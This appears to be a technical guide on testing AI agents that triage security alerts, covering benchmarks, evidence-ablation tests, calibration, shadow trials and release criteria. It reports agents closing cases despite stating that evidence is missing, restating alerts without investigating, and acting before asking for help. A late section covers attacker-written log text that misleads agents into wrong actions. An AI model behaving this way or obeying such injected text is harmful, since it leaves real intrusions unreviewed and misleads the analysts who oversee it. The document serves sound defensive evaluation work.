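1. The Strategist chooses the searches, and the software runs them. The software labels each result as matching records, no matches or a failed call.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict in writing and cites the stored results that support it. It has to do so after five tool calls at most.
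3. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge decides, or asks for another round of searches, up to three rounds in all. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close, it needs evidence that explains the activity as harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing.

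On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, which reflects the high share of attacks in the test (18%). It escalated only 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. AIDA made about twice as many tool calls before closing an alert as before escalating one, and it never reached a final verdict on an attack without at least one search that returned records.

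These are the best published results for this kind of work, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed 5 attacks and escalated no harmless alerts, which is better than AIDA. The Strategist's published instructions also include the rule that finding no related events is not evidence that a scanning alert is harmless, and nearly all the attacks were scanning alerts. The researchers adjusted the roles' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, many of which were probably similar to the test alerts.

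It is also unclear how much the Adversary and the Judge contribute. On 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks, the Strategist alone had an F1 score of 0.917 and the full AIDA system scored 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that are attacks, and its maximum is 1. Both versions missed 4 of the 54 attacks. The full system made one needless escalation, compared with five for the Strategist alone, but it used more than five times as many tokens.

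The pattern was clearer in the main test, where the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The Judge never caught an attack that the Strategist had wanted to close, so AIDA's lower miss rate came from the first stage. That stage differed from the other approaches mainly in its labelled results and its instructions to treat closing as the riskier decision, both of which a SOC can copy with little effort. The separate challenge may still be worth running to reduce needless escalations.

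AIDA did well on a second recording, missing 1 attack in 20, but that recording comes from the same family of datasets. Results also depended heavily on the model. AIDA scored 0.952 on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B. Even if all 225 attack alerts in the main test were independent, seven misses would put the upper bound on the miss rate at almost 6%, twice the example's limit for closing alerts unreviewed.

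### Agents that restate the alert

An agent can also reach the right verdict by repeating the alert. If an alert reads "possible stolen credentials", an agent may report that someone probably stole the credentials without finding out what the intruder did with them. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) call this "alert parroting" in *SIR-Bench*. They work at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and tested their company's own agent.

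Attacks staged in AWS cloud accounts, based on 129 anonymised incidents, produced 794 test cases, of which 475 are attacks. For each case, security engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation should establish. They marked a fact as novel if it was not in the alert and the agent would need a tool to discover it.

The agent correctly identified 97.1% of attacks and 73.4% of harmless cases. It called every expected tool in every category, but reported only 41.9% of the novel facts in the attack cases. Checking that an agent called the right tools therefore doesn't show that it used what they returned.

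The agent identified 96.3% of attacks involving malicious files but found only 18.0% of the novel facts, because the logs it could read did not cover activity inside a machine. It also wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless cases in this category. Its high detection rate may therefore come more from a tendency to flag such alerts than from investigation.

Some of the published totals can't be right. The overall figure of 41.9% equals the highest of the four category figures, but weighting the categories by number of attacks gives about 34%. The overall results also show more cases with at least five novel facts than with at least three, which is impossible.

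Begimher and colleagues assess whether the evidence supports a verdict by assuming that no attack occurred until the agent's findings show otherwise. This is a demanding standard for an agent that reports an attack, but an agent that closes an alert can meet it by finding nothing. A SOC that uses this method to test closures needs to reverse the assumption, so that the alert is presumed real and the agent must have evidence that explains it.

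### Grading the tool calls

Elastic, which sells a SIEM and a security agent that runs on it, grades models on their actions as well as their written answers. It simulates an intrusion in a working copy of its product and gives every model the same 21 requests, such as deciding whether an alert is a real threat. The software stores each tool call with its arguments and result. It then removes the models' names, and a person or a language model scores the work from 1 to 10.

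If a task required a tool call that the model never made, the score can't exceed 6, however plausible the answer. For example, one task asks whether a file is malicious. The file is a harmless test file that antivirus products flag by design, so a reputation service always returns the same result for its hash. A model that calls the file malicious without querying the service is right but scores at most 6.

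A SOC can apply the same rule to any agent that stores its tool calls, so the method is useful even though Elastic has a commercial interest in the results. As a test of closures, though, it never credits a model for closing an alert on good evidence, because the staged intrusion is always real. A score of 6 out of 10 is also generous for an unsupported answer. A SOC should count a closure made without the necessary searches as a failure, even if the alert was harmless.

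### Checking the searches behind each closure

To apply that rule, an analyst writes down what a competent colleague would need to know before closing each alert. The analyst should do this before seeing the agent's record, which would otherwise influence the list. In a harmless version of the clerk's case, the agent closes the alert and the comparison looks like this:

| Needed before closing | Required search | What the agent searched | Result |
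|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Warsaw address belong to the company's VPN? | VPN list for that day | VPN list for that day | Met |
| Who owns the new device? | Endpoint tool, current owner | Endpoint tool, current owner | Met |
| Did the address try other accounts? | All sign-ins from it, previous seven days | Sign-ins from it, previous 24 hours | Too narrow |
| Did anyone change the mailbox? | Changes from 09:40 until at least 10:10 | Nothing | Never made |

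The closure was correct, but the agent would have missed an intruder who tried other accounts three days earlier. The team should count the closure as unsupported.

The list should specify facts and time windows, not exact queries, because an agent may find the same fact with a different query. Some disagreement over what belongs on the list is normal. When two security engineers listed the novel facts for the same SIR-Bench case, their lists overlapped by 81% on average. Two analysts should agree on one list for each alert type and add to it for unusual cases.

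This test takes much less work than measuring the miss rate because it needs no attacks. An agent that closes 1,782 harmless alerts a week provides plenty of closures to sample. Suppose 28 of 100 sampled closures lacked a required search or searched too short a time period. All 100 verdicts could still be correct, but the team would know that in 28 cases the agent had not ruled out an attack it was supposed to check for.

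The team can also have the software enforce the list by keeping a sign-in alert open until the required searches have finished. The agent then cannot skip a search, but it might still ignore the results.

### Removing the decisive evidence

To test whether the agent's decision to close an alert depends on the evidence, the team can remove the evidence that justified the closure and run the case again. Only the frozen copy of the logs changes, and the connectors work normally. In the harmless version of the clerk's case, the team deletes the record of who owns the new device. The agent should now escalate, because an intruder with the clerk's password could also have connected through the company's VPN from an unknown device.

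The test needs a control, because a verdict may change for reasons other than the missing evidence. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of how agents investigate long intrusions, has a suitable one. It pairs each version that lacks the evidence of one attack action with a version that lacks the same number of unrelated records from the same log. A later check found that nine of ten such pairs worked as intended, but in the tenth the evidence was missing from both versions. A SOC should therefore run the decisive query by hand on each version before testing the agent.

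Suppose the team takes 20 correct closures and runs each version five times:

| Version of the logs | Right verdict | Runs that closed the alert, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Close | 97 |
| Unrelated records removed | Close | 96 |
| Decisive record removed | Escalate | 60 |

The removal reduced closures from 96 to 60. As a share, the drop is

1 − 60/96 = 37.5%

An agent that relied fully on the decisive record would score close to 100%. This measure is adapted from *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models that check factual claims against supplied sentences. The test removed the sentences a model had cited, so the model should then have answered that it lacked enough information. Instead, the models often kept their verdicts, sometimes citing an irrelevant sentence.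 The paper attributes this partly to facts the models remembered from training. A SOC agent can't have learned in training who owns the clerk's device, but it may have a general expectation that most sign-in alerts are harmless.

A verdict that stays the same after the removal may still be right, because a second record may support it equally well. For example, a purchase order in the ticket system might also show that the device belongs to the clerk. Deng and colleagues therefore remove whatever the model cites next and run it again, for a fixed number of rounds. If the agent still closes the alert when no record explains the new device, the closure doesn't rest on evidence.

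The agent's written explanation is a poor substitute for this test. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from the material given to a forecasting model. Across 1,303 removals, changes in the forecast correlated only weakly (0.215) with changes in the written reasoning.

The team should run the test on attack cases too. Under the rule in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), removing records may make a verdict unknown but must never reverse it. Suppose the agent escalated the real attack on the clerk's account because of the six failed sign-ins from Warsaw. If the team removes those records, the new device and the unfamiliar address are still unexplained, so the agent should still escalate. If it closes the alert, it has wrongly treated the missing records as evidence that the activity was harmless.

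The team can test for the opposite error by adding evidence, such as an entry for a forwarding rule created at 09:46, to the mailbox log of a harmless case that the agent always closes. If the agent searches the mailbox, receives the entry and still closes the alert, the search did not influence its verdict. If the entry never appears in the agent's results, the search was too narrow, and the query record will show which hours or accounts it left out.

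## Testing unfamiliar cases

The tests described so far use alerts much like those the agent's owners expected when they configured it. After release, the agent will also get alerts unlike any of these. It can't solve all of them, but it should recognize when it lacks the evidence for a verdict and pass the alert to an analyst with a note of what is missing.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar case

| Kind | Example | Right behaviour |
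|---|---|---|
| Attack technique absent from the test set | The team tested the agent on stolen passwords, but an intruder persuades the clerk to give a malicious app access to the mailbox | Investigate what the app did, and escalate unless a record explains it |
| New log source or alert type | The company buys a second VPN product, whose alerts use different fields | Escalate every alert of that type until the team has tested the agent on it |
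| Legitimate change | Part of the accounts team moves to Warsaw, and 60 people sign in from there for the first time | Close if a record of the move covers this person, device and date; otherwise escalate |
| Deciding fact outside the agent's reach | The logs fit both a business trip and a stolen password | Escalate with the question that would settle the case |

The agent can handle a new technique well without recognising it, but it must not close an alert merely because it can't match the activity to a known attack. New alert types are easier to handle, because ordinary software can check each alert against a list of tested types and send alerts of any other type to analysts before they reach the model.

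Legitimate change can lead to two opposite errors. If the agent escalates all 60 Warsaw sign-ins separately, analysts answer the same question 60 times, so the software should group such alerts. If the agent instead treats all sign-ins from Warsaw as harmless, it will close the alert when an intruder there uses a salesperson's password.

If only the clerk can confirm their own location, a useful escalation would be, "I could not establish whether the clerk was in Warsaw at 09:40. Ask the clerk by phone, because someone else may control the mailbox." If the agent writes only "uncertain, needs review," the analyst has to repeat the investigation.

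### Why random splits overstate readiness

Alerts come in groups, so splitting past alerts at random, a common way to build a test, can leave few unfamiliar cases in the test half. Suppose engineers adjust the agent's instructions on one half and test it on the other, and each intruder set off five similar alerts. An alert in the test half is unfamiliar only if the other four also landed there, which has a (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, chance of happening. For the other 94% of test alerts, engineers have already adjusted the agent on a similar alert.

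Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in Android malware detectors in *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from later years, with a realistic share of malware. Performance was up to 50% lower than in tests that ignored time and used unrealistic shares of malware. A SOC agent may lose less performance because its language model has general knowledge, while those detectors learned only from their training samples. However, the agent's instructions, examples and confidence threshold still come from past alerts.

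The team should therefore hold out whole groups of cases. To hold out password spraying, for example, engineers remove it from the agent's instructions, worked examples, lists of required searches and memory of earlier cases, then test the agent on password-spraying alerts. They repeat this for each other technique. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* to test software that detects attacks on AI agents. They grouped 12 attack mechanisms into seven families, left out one family at a time, and report that their detectors still worked on the omitted families.

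The team can hold out products and months in the same way. It can configure the agent on alerts from one endpoint tool and test it on those from another, or configure it on alerts from January to August and test it on those from September to November. A second dataset is not enough if it resembles the first, as it did in Tsegai and colleagues' test of AIDA.

Holding out a technique, such as password spraying, tests only the SOC's own configuration, because the underlying model's training data may have included it. Testing a technique that is new to the model itself requires incidents from after its training.

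The results also need a control. For the simulated company, Canale wrote 16 attack types before tuning the detection rules and ten afterwards. A complete system, with Gemini 4 reviewing the alerts, caught 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the later types (17%). Most of that loss probably occurred before the model reviewed any alerts, since the detection rate of the tuned rules alone fell from 85% to 22%.

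Canale also trained a small model without the ten later types. It wrongly closed 36% of 83 attack alerts of those types, compared with 11% of alerts about familiar attacks. But 56 of the 83 alerts concerned a single type, the misuse of emergency access. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, which had no such training, closed 54% of the same 83 alerts, so these alerts may simply be hard. A SOC can separate difficulty from unfamiliarity by running its held-out cases on two versions of the agent, one configured with the technique and one without it.

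### Altering known cases

Past alerts may contain few unfamiliar cases, but the team can make more by changing one fact in a case it understands. In one version of the clerk's alert, the endpoint tool shows that the IT department issued the new device to the clerk that morning, and the agent should close the alert. In the other, the device belongs to someone outside the company, and the agent should escalate. The agent passes only if it gets both versions right.

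*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of general tasks, such as travel booking and file management. The agent should act in one version of each task and refuse or ask a question in the other, for example because a tool fails or two sources conflict. It must get both versions right to score, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. A model's skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to its ability to judge when to stop.

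Some agents asked for help too late. They had already cancelled a flight when they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A SOC agent makes the same mistake if it revokes the clerk's sessions and then reports that it is uncertain, so the test has to check the action log as well as the verdict.

The team should also remove business context, such as job roles, working hours, on-call rotas and the list of company devices. A careful agent would close fewer alerts with less information, but flash-lite closed more alerts for real attacks when Canale removed this context. The share of attacks that still had an open alert fell from 30% to 21%, while the number of false alarms stayed the same.

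To test how an agent handles legitimate change, engineers can add a reorganisation to the frozen logs, in which 60 employees move to Warsaw and sign in from there, with matching entries in the personnel system. They should also add one intruder who signs in from Warsaw that same week, using an account that isn't part of the move. An agent that closes all 61 alerts has wrongly treated the reorganisation as an explanation for every sign-in from Warsaw.

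### Cases that nobody can settle

Some test cases should have no determinable answer. The team can take them from old incidents that analysts never resolved, or create them by deleting every record that would reveal the answer to a familiar case.

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested models on official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects, many of which end with "cause undetermined". A model requested evidence over several turns, then either closed the case with a cause or left it open. Gemini 3.8 Flash closed all 23 cases that had a known cause, but also 17 of the 41 that investigators had left undetermined. In one, it wrote that the cause of an aircraft's loss of power could not be determined and closed the case anyway. A SOC therefore has to score the agent's verdict, because the agent may write that evidence is missing and still close the case.

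An agent can easily pass such a test for the wrong reason. Gemini left 24 of the 41 undetermined cases open (58.5%) and scored 100% on the other group, for an average of 79.3%. A rule that didn't use the evidence and gave each source of cases its most common answer scored 83.0%, because most of the aviation and vehicle-defect investigations ended without a cause and most of the others found one. If all the unsettled cases in a SOC test came from laptops without endpoint logs, the agent could pass by escalating whenever those logs were missing. Each source should therefore supply both settled and unsettled cases.

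The team should also grade the missing evidence that the agent names. Bi and colleagues checked whether it was specific, whether it was really absent and whether it matched the reason the investigators gave. Their small trained model left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open, but it named the specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open. Another version, trained without examples of open cases, never left a case open. An agent's worked examples should therefore include some that end in escalation because evidence is missing.

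### What a confidence score can tell a team

Many agents state how confident they are, and a team can use that number to decide which alerts to escalate. For the example agent, let the score be the stated chance that an alert is an attack, so "harmless, 90% confident" becomes 0.1. Three terms describe how such scores work:

- Calibration is the match between scores and real frequencies. If a well-calibrated agent gives 200 alerts a score of 0.1, about 20 of them are attacks.
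- Discrimination is the ability to give attacks higher scores than harmless alerts.
- Selective prediction means giving an answer only when confident enough. For this agent, it means closing alerts that score below a threshold and escalating the rest.

An agent can be well calibrated but have no discrimination, the ability to tell attacks from harmless alerts. If 1% of alerts are attacks and the agent scores every alert 0.01, its calibration is perfect, but no threshold can separate the attacks. Another agent might score every attack 0.3 and every harmless alert 0.2. Those scores are poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.25 separates the two groups perfectly. As *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, rescaling the scores doesn't affect selection as long as their order stays the same. Discrimination therefore matters more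 for choosing which alerts to close, while calibration matters when an analyst uses a score such as "95% confident" to decide how carefully to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had improved in calibration, but that discrimination had not improved on one of their two benchmarks.

Calibration also depends on the share of alerts that are attacks. Suppose 10% of attacks and 10% of harmless alerts receive a score near 0.25. In a test set of 100 attacks and 300 harmless alerts, 40 alerts receive that score and 10 of them are attacks, so the score looks accurate. In a live week, when attacks are rarer, about 200 alerts might receive that score and only 2 of them, or 1%, would be attacks. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes this effect and also cites evidence that agents tend to be overconfident.

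The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In Canale's tests, flash-lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. The small trained model gave a confidence of 0.9 for every alert, so no confidence threshold could separate one alert from another.

### Miss rate against alerts escalated

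To choose a threshold, the team runs the agent on labelled alerts and sorts them by score. At each possible threshold, it counts the share of attacks that fall below (the miss rate, m) and the share of harmless alerts at or above it (h). The example agent would then escalate

20 × (1 − m) + 1,980 × h

alerts a week. The results below are invented and assume a test set large enough to ignore sampling error. Each escalation takes an analyst 15 minutes.

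| Escalate at or above | Familiar attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Escalations a week | Analyst hours a week | Held-out attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% | 56 (3%) | 14 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 5% | 117 (6%) | 29 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 9% | 198 (10%) | 49 | 30% |
| 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 515 (26%) | 129 | 15% |

The curve plots the miss rate against the share of alerts escalated. It falls from 100%, when the agent escalates nothing, to zero, when it escalates everything. An agent that picked alerts at random would produce a straight line, missing 90% of attacks when it escalated 10% of alerts. The further the curve lies below that line, the better the agent distinguishes attacks from harmless alerts.

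Escalating 10% of 2,000 weekly alerts gives analysts 200 to review, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. The 15-minute figure assumes the agent's notes save the analyst much of the work, since the median investigation in Kohgadai's survey took three times as long. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.03 catches two more attacks every five weeks but takes about 80 more hours a week, or roughly 200 hours for each extra attack caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an undetected intruder could do.

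Some methods choose the threshold automatically. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) tests thresholds on labelled cases and selects the largest one that keeps an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers below a target. A SOC should limit the miss rate instead, because an agent that closed every alert would meet a 1% error limit if fewer than 1% of alerts were real attacks.

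### Why the threshold can fail on new cases

At a threshold of 0.1, the agent in the table misses 3% of familiar attacks but 30% of those that use a held-out technique. The team chose 0.1 because few familiar attacks scored below it, but unfamiliar ones may score lower. An agent with no instructions about malicious apps may see a normal sign-in followed by a routine permission request and score the alert 0.02.

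Legitimate changes in an organisation can also affect alert scores. If a reorganisation doubled the share of harmless alerts scoring above the threshold from 9% to 18%, analysts would receive about 376 escalations a week and need 94 hours to handle them.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's raw confidence can be unreliable on questions from a new field, and gives no guarantee for its own method after the dataset changes. A model can still rank cases well when its threshold no longer gives the intended error rate. Canale trained a malware detector on three months of files and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Over the next eleven months, the detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, but it flagged 0.35% of harmless files in one month and 0.62% in another.

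A team that trains its own model can also build a poor threshold into it. Canale trained the small model further with a reward that gave 1 point for closing a harmless alert and nothing for sending it for review. For an attack, closing lost 1 point and review earned half a point. If p is the chance of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p points on average and review earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. The model had closed 36% of attacks of unseen types before this training, and it closed between 43% and 86% after each of the six training runs. The reward may explain the increase, but this is uncertain because making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger had mixed results.

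The team should recheck the threshold on each new month of alerts. For techniques nobody has seen yet, the team needs rules that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as escalating every alert about an administrator's account.

### Agents that overuse "uncertain" or "benign"

The Norwegian alert-investigation study by Eilertsen and colleagues shows how differently models can behave under the same instructions. The table covers 200 runs per model, 100 on logs from the web-server attack and 100 on logs from the quiet period. "Uncertain" counts as an escalation.

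| Model | Attack runs closed | Harmless runs escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3% | 15% |

GPT-5-mini called the attack malicious in every run and the quiet period uncertain in every run, even though it asked for a second round of searches in 98 of the 100 quiet runs. A SOC using it this way would save no analyst time. Closing the "uncertain" cases without review could miss an attack, even though all of them were harmless in these runs. When the researchers gave the model only the alert and a summary of the logs, it also called the attack uncertain in every run. An "uncertain" verdict could therefore mean a quiet server or an attack that the model had not investigated.

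Without the investigation steps, Gemma called everything benign, often with no justification. It was therefore right in every quiet run and wrong in every attack run, and would have scored perfectly on a test with only harmless alerts. The paper's figures show that the other three models mostly answered "uncertain" about the attack without those steps, although its text reports that all four called it benign.

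Eilertsen and colleagues argue that an uncertain verdict is better than a wrong one. That is reasonable as long as analysts have time to review the uncertain alerts. If the example agent escalated all its harmless alerts, analysts would spend 495 hours a week reviewing them at 15 minutes each. The team should set a limit on "uncertain" verdicts before the test and report them separately from alerts the agent classifies as attacks.

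### Triage during organisational change

Canale's triage tests covered two simulated days with a service launch, a reorganisation, a holiday and late logs. The detection software raised about 33 false alarms a day. Both Gemini models closed about 90% of them, leaving analysts roughly three a day. But of the 59 alerts that showed the models an attack, Gemini 4 wrongly closed 21 and Flash-lite closed 31. This left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert under Gemini 4 and 17 under Flash-lite.

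A stricter rule let flash-lite close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software rated the risk below 0.9. Wrong closures fell from 31 to 17 and lost attacks from 17 to 11, but false alarms rose by 4.6 a day. In each of the 17 remaining wrong closures, the model had labelled an attack alert harmless with at least 90% confidence.

Every triage test included the organisational change, so these results don't show how many of the errors it caused. The same kinds of change raised the detection software's false alarms only from 30 to 35 a day. The simulation also contained about 49 attacks a day among 200 employees, far more than a real company would see. A SOC can measure the effect of a reorganisation by having the agent triage the same alerts with and without it in the logs.

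Canale's recommended design improves the detection stage and limits which alerts the model can close by sending the most serious ones directly to analysts. Across three simulations, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25. In three new simulations, which Canale generated after finalizing the design, Gemini 4 closed four attacks, including two of types that were absent from the tuning. A SOC should likewise keep some cases unused until it has finished changing the agent.

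### Text that an attacker may have written

The team should test any log text that an attacker can write, such as file names and email subject lines, as untrusted input in both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

An agent investigating an attack has to read text the attacker left behind. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) therefore scores what the agent does after reading it. Four models each handled 40 simulated incidents, with tools to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. They took at least one wrong action of this kind in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, depending on the model. They checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions. Every incident contained hostile text, so these figures don't show how many errors the text caused. Barnes treats acting too readily as a separate weakness.

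A SOC can measure the effect of hostile text by running each case several times with the text and several times without it. The agent fails if the text makes it close an alert about a real attack or act on an account outside the alert. The agent should not close an alert based on information in a field that an attacker can write to unless a record outside the attacker's control confirms that information.

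## Running the agent beside analysts and deciding on release

The tests described so far rely on cases that the team selected, altered or built. In a shadow trial, the agent runs on live alerts, but its verdicts and actions have no effect. The team can then compare the agent's verdicts with those of analysts, at normal working volume and speed, before anyone depends on the agent.

### Setting up a shadow trial

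The agent investigates each alert as it fires, while analysts work the same alerts in the usual way. The agent's software stores the verdict and any action the agent would have requested. The team should remove the agent's permission to change tickets, accounts or machines rather than rely on a "test mode" setting in the agent's software, which could fail.

Analysts and the agent should not see each other's verdicts. The team stores the agent's verdicts outside the ticket system and gives the agent a copy of each ticket from when the alert fired, before the analyst added notes. If a product always shows the agent's summary on the alert page, analysts can record a provisional verdict before they open the page.

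Many SOCs leave some alerts uninvestigated. These alerts have no human verdict to compare with the agent's, so the team should also review a random sample of them.

Four weeks of the example agent's work would cover 8,000 alerts, about 80 of them attacks. At the start, nobody knows which 80.

### Why reviewing only disagreements hides errors

The cheapest way to score the trial is to have a senior analyst check only the alerts on which the agent and the first analyst disagreed. Suppose the two handled the 80 attacks like this:

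| | Analyst finds the attack | Analyst closes the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 70 | 5 |
| Agent closes | 2 | 3 |

Reviewing the disagreements reveals seven attacks that only the agent or only the analysts caught, bringing the known total to 77. The agent appears to have missed 2 of these, or 2.6%. Its actual miss rate is 6.3% (5 of 80), because the agent and the analysts both closed the alerts for three other attacks, and nobody reviewed those alerts.

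Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration pays special attention to its problems in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used a third test to recheck the 86 results on which a new test and an established one disagreed. The third test agreed with the new one on 55 of them. The researchers changed no results because they had rechecked only the disagreements and the third test could also be wrong.

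The agent and the analysts are likely to make the same errors when they search the same logs in the same way. The five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested all closed the same 26 attack alerts. AIDA, which follows a different procedure, escalated 23 of them. When the agent and an analyst both close an alert, the reviewer should therefore start from the logs and the list of required searches, without seeing either verdict. Mixing these alerts with ones where the two disagreed keeps the reviewer from guessing which alerts they agreed on.

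A random sample of the alerts that both the agent and the analysts closed will rarely include a missed attack. In the example trial, a sample of 300 from the roughly 7,100 such alerts would have only a one-in-eight chance of including any of the three missed attacks. The sample is better at finding common faults, such as closures without a required search. To measure how often both miss an attack, the team can stage a few dozen attacks during the trial without telling the analysts on shift, and count how many both close.

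### How a verdict on screen changes an analyst's judgement

After release, analysts will see the agent's verdicts, so their own will no longer be independent. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that analysts shown an AI verdict that an alert was safe missed three times as many attacks as those working without the AI. The primary study is very probably Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, where the miss rates are 46% and 17%, a ratio of 2.7.

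Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's own phishing agent. The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

- 52 analysts worked without AI and received the emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious first.
- 59 received the emails in that same order, but with no verdicts and no mention of AI.

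The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email that carried a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation. Of the analysts who saw that verdict, 46% called the email harmless, compared with 17% of those without AI. They accepted it even though Bono had told them that about 5% of such verdicts were wrong. Correct "not malicious" verdicts raised the share of harmless emails that analysts judged correctly from 65% to 86%. False "malicious" verdicts made no clear difference.

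The main result depends on one planted email per analyst. That email came later in the queue, on average, for analysts who saw the verdicts, so fatigue or expectation may explain part of the gap. The third group's results on the planted email could separate the effect of order from the effect of the verdict, but the paper does not report them.

The trial's figures suggest that having analysts review emails the agent calls harmless can still help when the agent makes mistakes, although Bono concludes that they gain little from it because they will probably agree with the agent. Suppose an agent catches 80% of malicious emails. In the trial, analysts confirmed 88% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts, so if they read only the emails it flagged, they would catch 0.8 × 88%, or 70%, of the attacks. They also caught 54% of the malicious emails the agent called harmless, so reading the rest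 would add 0.2 × 54%, or another 11%. They would have to read five times as many emails to do this.

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports much more favourable results for people working with AI. Analysts using Dropzone AI's product finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate than those working by hand with ordinary tools. The alliance randomly assigned 148 people to the two groups, and each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about a cloud storage bucket and one about failed sign-ins. Dropzone AI supported the project but, according to the alliance's announcement, had no influence on the content.

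The accuracy gains are in percentage points. The alliance's article *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports 97% accuracy against 68% for the manual group on the storage alert, and 85% against 63% on the sign-ins. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual group's accuracy as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points, but the alliance's own figures are more authoritative.

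Both alerts in the study had already been escalated, and participants had to validate a malicious finding. The study therefore supports giving analysts an agent's help with escalated alerts, but it does not show whether they would notice an attack that the agent had wrongly called harmless. It does suggest that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although the manual group was wrong about a third of the time.

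The field study at WOSOC 2026, a workshop on SOC operations, is far smaller. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe how two researchers handled eight tickets in a university SOC, each once by hand and once with an agent the researchers had built. The US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research funded the work. The paper reports that the agent saved about 40% of the time, but that figure appears to leave out the one ticket on which it was slower, and the saving over all eight was 36%. When the manual attempt came first, the attempt with the agent took 56% less time, but when the agent came first, it took only 4% less. The study did not measure missed attacks, so it provides no evidence on whether review guards against them.

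A follow-up with the same funders comes closer to answering that question. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) followed six analysts who used the agent on 108 live tickets of their choice. The analysts reused the agent's text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. They often downgraded "malicious" and "uncertain" verdicts, but the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 "benign" ones. Those 38 may all have been right, but the analysts' agreement is weak evidence of that because they had read the agent's draft before deciding.

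Together, these studies suggest that human review is useful but weaker than assumed in the example's pass marks. If an agent misses 10% of attacks and analysts catch 70% of its wrong closures, as assumed, the combined miss rate is 3%. If analysts catch 54%, as in Bono's trial, it is 4.6%.

A SOC can strengthen the review by showing analysts the evidence first and asking for their own verdict before revealing the agent's. In the follow-up study, analysts hardly used the agent until its reports included screenshots from the original tools, which let them verify results quickly. But screenshots don't show searches the agent never made, so the report should also list any required searches that are missing.

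### The release decision

In the table below, the example agent's miss rate comes from the repeated runs. The other results are illustrative.

| Power | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a verdict | Miss rate of at most 10% | 6%, and probably no more than 9% | Allow |
| Escalate alerts | At most 20 of 300 harmless test alerts escalated | 30 of 300 | Refuse |
| Close alerts unreviewed | Upper bound of 3% on the miss rate | Upper bound of about 9% | Refuse |
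| Revoke sessions | No wrongful sign-outs on 300 harmless alerts, and never an account outside the alert | None on the 300, but one run signed out an account outside the alert | Refuse |

The agent may therefore only make recommendations. Analysts still decide every alert, though they can use its verdicts to choose which to open first. The remaining tests show what else has to change before it can close alerts by itself.

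| Test | Illustrative result | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
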